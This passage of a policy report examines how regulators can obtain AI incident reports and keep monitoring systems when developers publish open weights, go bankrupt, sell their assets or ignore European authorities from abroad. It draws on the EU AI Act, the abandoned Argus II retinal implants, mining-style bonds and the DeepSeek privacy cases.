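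Developers could use their licences to require users to report failures. But Özcan and colleagues point out that licence terms are hard to enforce, and cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models despite an explicit ban. A developer that added restrictions could also lose the open-source exemptions.

Deployers are more promising because a company that runs its own copy also controls the records. If the plant in the invented factory accident had run an open model on its own computers, it could have kept both the text the model processed and the valve command. Publishing the weights can therefore give an authority better evidence about a single accident, although the authority loses the developer's view across many customers.

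### When the developer fails or drops the product

A bankrupt developer usually stops paying for the servers that run its model. If nobody else hosts the model, it then stops running and cannot cause new accidents. But the developer may never report earlier accidents, and the cloud company may delete the logs when it closes the account.

Article 18 of the AI Act deals with part of this problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation and quality-management records for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state must decide how these records stay available to authorities if the provider or its representative goes bankrupt or closes during that time. A state could require the trustee who takes charge of a bankrupt company's property to deposit the records with the authority.

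In July 2026 the EU postponed Article 18, along with other rules. The article's list does not include activity logs, so officials could find out how the company designed the system but not what the system did on the day of an accident.

Article 53, which requires documentation for general-purpose models, has no comparable rule on bankruptcy. A developer outside the EU must normally have a representative there that keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. The AI Office might therefore get a failed American developer's documents more easily than a failed French one's, if the representative's contract survives the bankruptcy.

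When a company goes bankrupt, American law freezes most cases against it but lets governments continue those that enforce safety or consumer protection laws. The government must still join the other creditors to collect a penalty. An order to preserve logs would be more useful than a penalty, because the bankruptcy trustee could carry it out cheaply.

If another company buys the whole developer, the developer remains the same legal entity and must still report. If the buyer takes only the weights and logs, the old reporting duties may stay with the seller, now an empty company, because the AI Act has no clear rule requiring the buyer to report the seller's past incidents. An authority should ask for the logs before such a sale, because privacy law may prevent the buyer from receiving users' conversations.

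The rules are clearer for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give the new provider technical access. A bankrupt company may have no employees left to do this. The threshold for a substantial modification is also unclear. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

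The weights also need protection during a sale. Developers that sign the EU Code agree to guard a model against theft until they publish or decommission it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A trustee looking for a buyer would have to pay for that security with money that would otherwise go to creditors. Deleting the weights would be cheaper, but it would destroy an asset and possibly evidence.

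From December 2027 at the earliest, the European Commission's *Article 26* will automatically pass the provider's reporting duties in Article 73 to any deployer that cannot reach the provider of a high-risk system after a serious incident. If the factory's system counted as high-risk, the plant would have to report the burns itself. It would have no information about similar accidents at other plants, so the authority would have to collect reports from each of them.

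### The abandoned retinal implants

The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people had received one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The company began phasing out the implant in 2019, nearly collapsed in 2020 and later planned a merger with a company that made no eye implants.

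Patients could no longer get upgrades or easily replace broken parts. One of them, Ross Doerr, said Second Sight had not contacted any patients after its financial difficulties. Implants could also fail with little warning. Science Friday reported that Barbara Campbell's beeped and shut down while she was changing trains in the New York subway. An implant that no longer works can still interfere with MRI scans, and removing it may be painful or expensive.

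These patients needed spare parts, repairs and someone to answer their questions. Withdrawing Second Sight's permission to sell the implant would not have helped them, since the company had already stopped making it. An authority could order a company to provide this support, but a company that has dismissed the necessary staff may be unable to comply.

The Argus II is a better comparison for AI built into devices than for a chatbot on a developer's servers. Software in an implant or a factory controller could keep running for years after its maker closed. Anders Sandberg compares the case with home automation, games and robots that stop working when their makers end support. An AI system that kept running could be worse than one that stopped, because users would still depend on it while nobody was monitoring it.

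### Paying for monitoring in advance

A legislature could require developers to arrange funding for monitoring before they fail. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires this, but American coal-mining law requires mining companies to post bonds that can be used to restore the land if they do not restore it themselves. Under a similar rule for AI, a bank or insurer would promise to pay the authority if a developer stopped monitoring its system.

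Suppose it costs $2 million a year to store an abandoned system's logs, answer complaints and investigate incidents. Covering three years of this work would require a $6 million bond. If the issuer charged 2% a year, the developer would pay $120,000 a year while it was in business. That is trivial for a developer with $20 billion in revenue but could be a serious burden for a start-up. The size of the bond should therefore depend on how many people use the system and how much harm it could do.

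Ordinary liability insurance is less suited than a bond to funding a team that monitors an abandoned product, because it pays victims or covers legal costs. The insurer may also refuse a claim if the developer concealed a known problem, and the cover may lapse when a struggling company stops paying premiums. A bond could stay in force for a fixed period after the last payment.

The new monitoring team would need access to the system as well as money, so the developer would have to place current documentation, logs and passwords with a third party. For a hosted model, the deposit might include the weights, which would create another target for thieves. If the weights were open, the team could gather complaints but could not see how most people used their copies.

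A bond would not make the owners of a failing company more honest, because the bond's issuer would bear most of the cost. It would be useful mainly because an authority could continue the monitoring without finding money in its own budget or waiting for a bankruptcy court.

### When the developer is abroad and does not answer

A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there, unless the open-source exemption applies. Under Article 54, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the developer has met its duties, including incident reporting for models with systemic risk. The representative must also answer reasoned requests from the AI Office, which can contact the representative instead of the developer.

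If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the contract and immediately tell the AI Office why. The Office would then receive a warning even if the developer stayed silent. But the representative cannot recognise a hidden incident if the developer controls everything it sees. It also depends on the developer's fees, which it would lose by ending the contract. The AI Office would then have no local contact.

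The developer would then have to appoint another representative. If it did not, it would breach Article 54. The Commission has explicit power to order compliance with that article but not with the duty to report incidents, so it could have a clearer case about the missing representative than about the missing incident report.

The first formal requests for information, in August 2026, put some pressure on developers to appoint a representative. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, concludes that the Office expects them to have one. His firm sells this service, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it has also seen the Office's approach first-hand. He adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies can decline to answer simple requests about AI systems, but that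 developers of general-purpose models do not have this option.

The Commission can collect the fine from money or property in the EU, but courts elsewhere do not normally enforce another government's penalties. A developer with no European assets might therefore lose only its access to the European market.

A developer that ignores the Commission's letters may ignore a request to withdraw the model. For high-risk systems, authorities will also be able to act against importers and distributors in the EU. An importer must check that a foreign provider has a representative, and a national authority can prohibit a dangerous system if the provider does not correct it. These powers are less useful against a chatbot that customers use directly on a foreign website.

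European data protection authorities faced a similar problem with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025, Italy's authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to both companies as illegal content after DeepSeek failed to comply with her request. An app store must assess such a report, but does not necessarily have to remove the app.

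These cases concerned privacy law, not missing incident reports, but an AI authority could approach the same app stores. Removing an app makes a model harder for ordinary users to reach and gives the developer a reason to respond. It does not remove open weights, and DeepSeek had already published the weights of its best-known model, R1.

Some duties can pass from the developer to European businesses. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider. It can report its own product's failures, but it may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

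A European business also cannot necessarily avoid the Act by running an AI system abroad. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that the Act can apply to a foreign user if the system's output is used in the EU. An authority could therefore question a European parent company about a system that its Chinese subsidiary runs. But the company may not know which model it depends on. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators are concerned companies may unwittingly take on risk through open-source software that relies heavily on Chinese AI. Such a company would first have to ask its software supplier which model the software uses.
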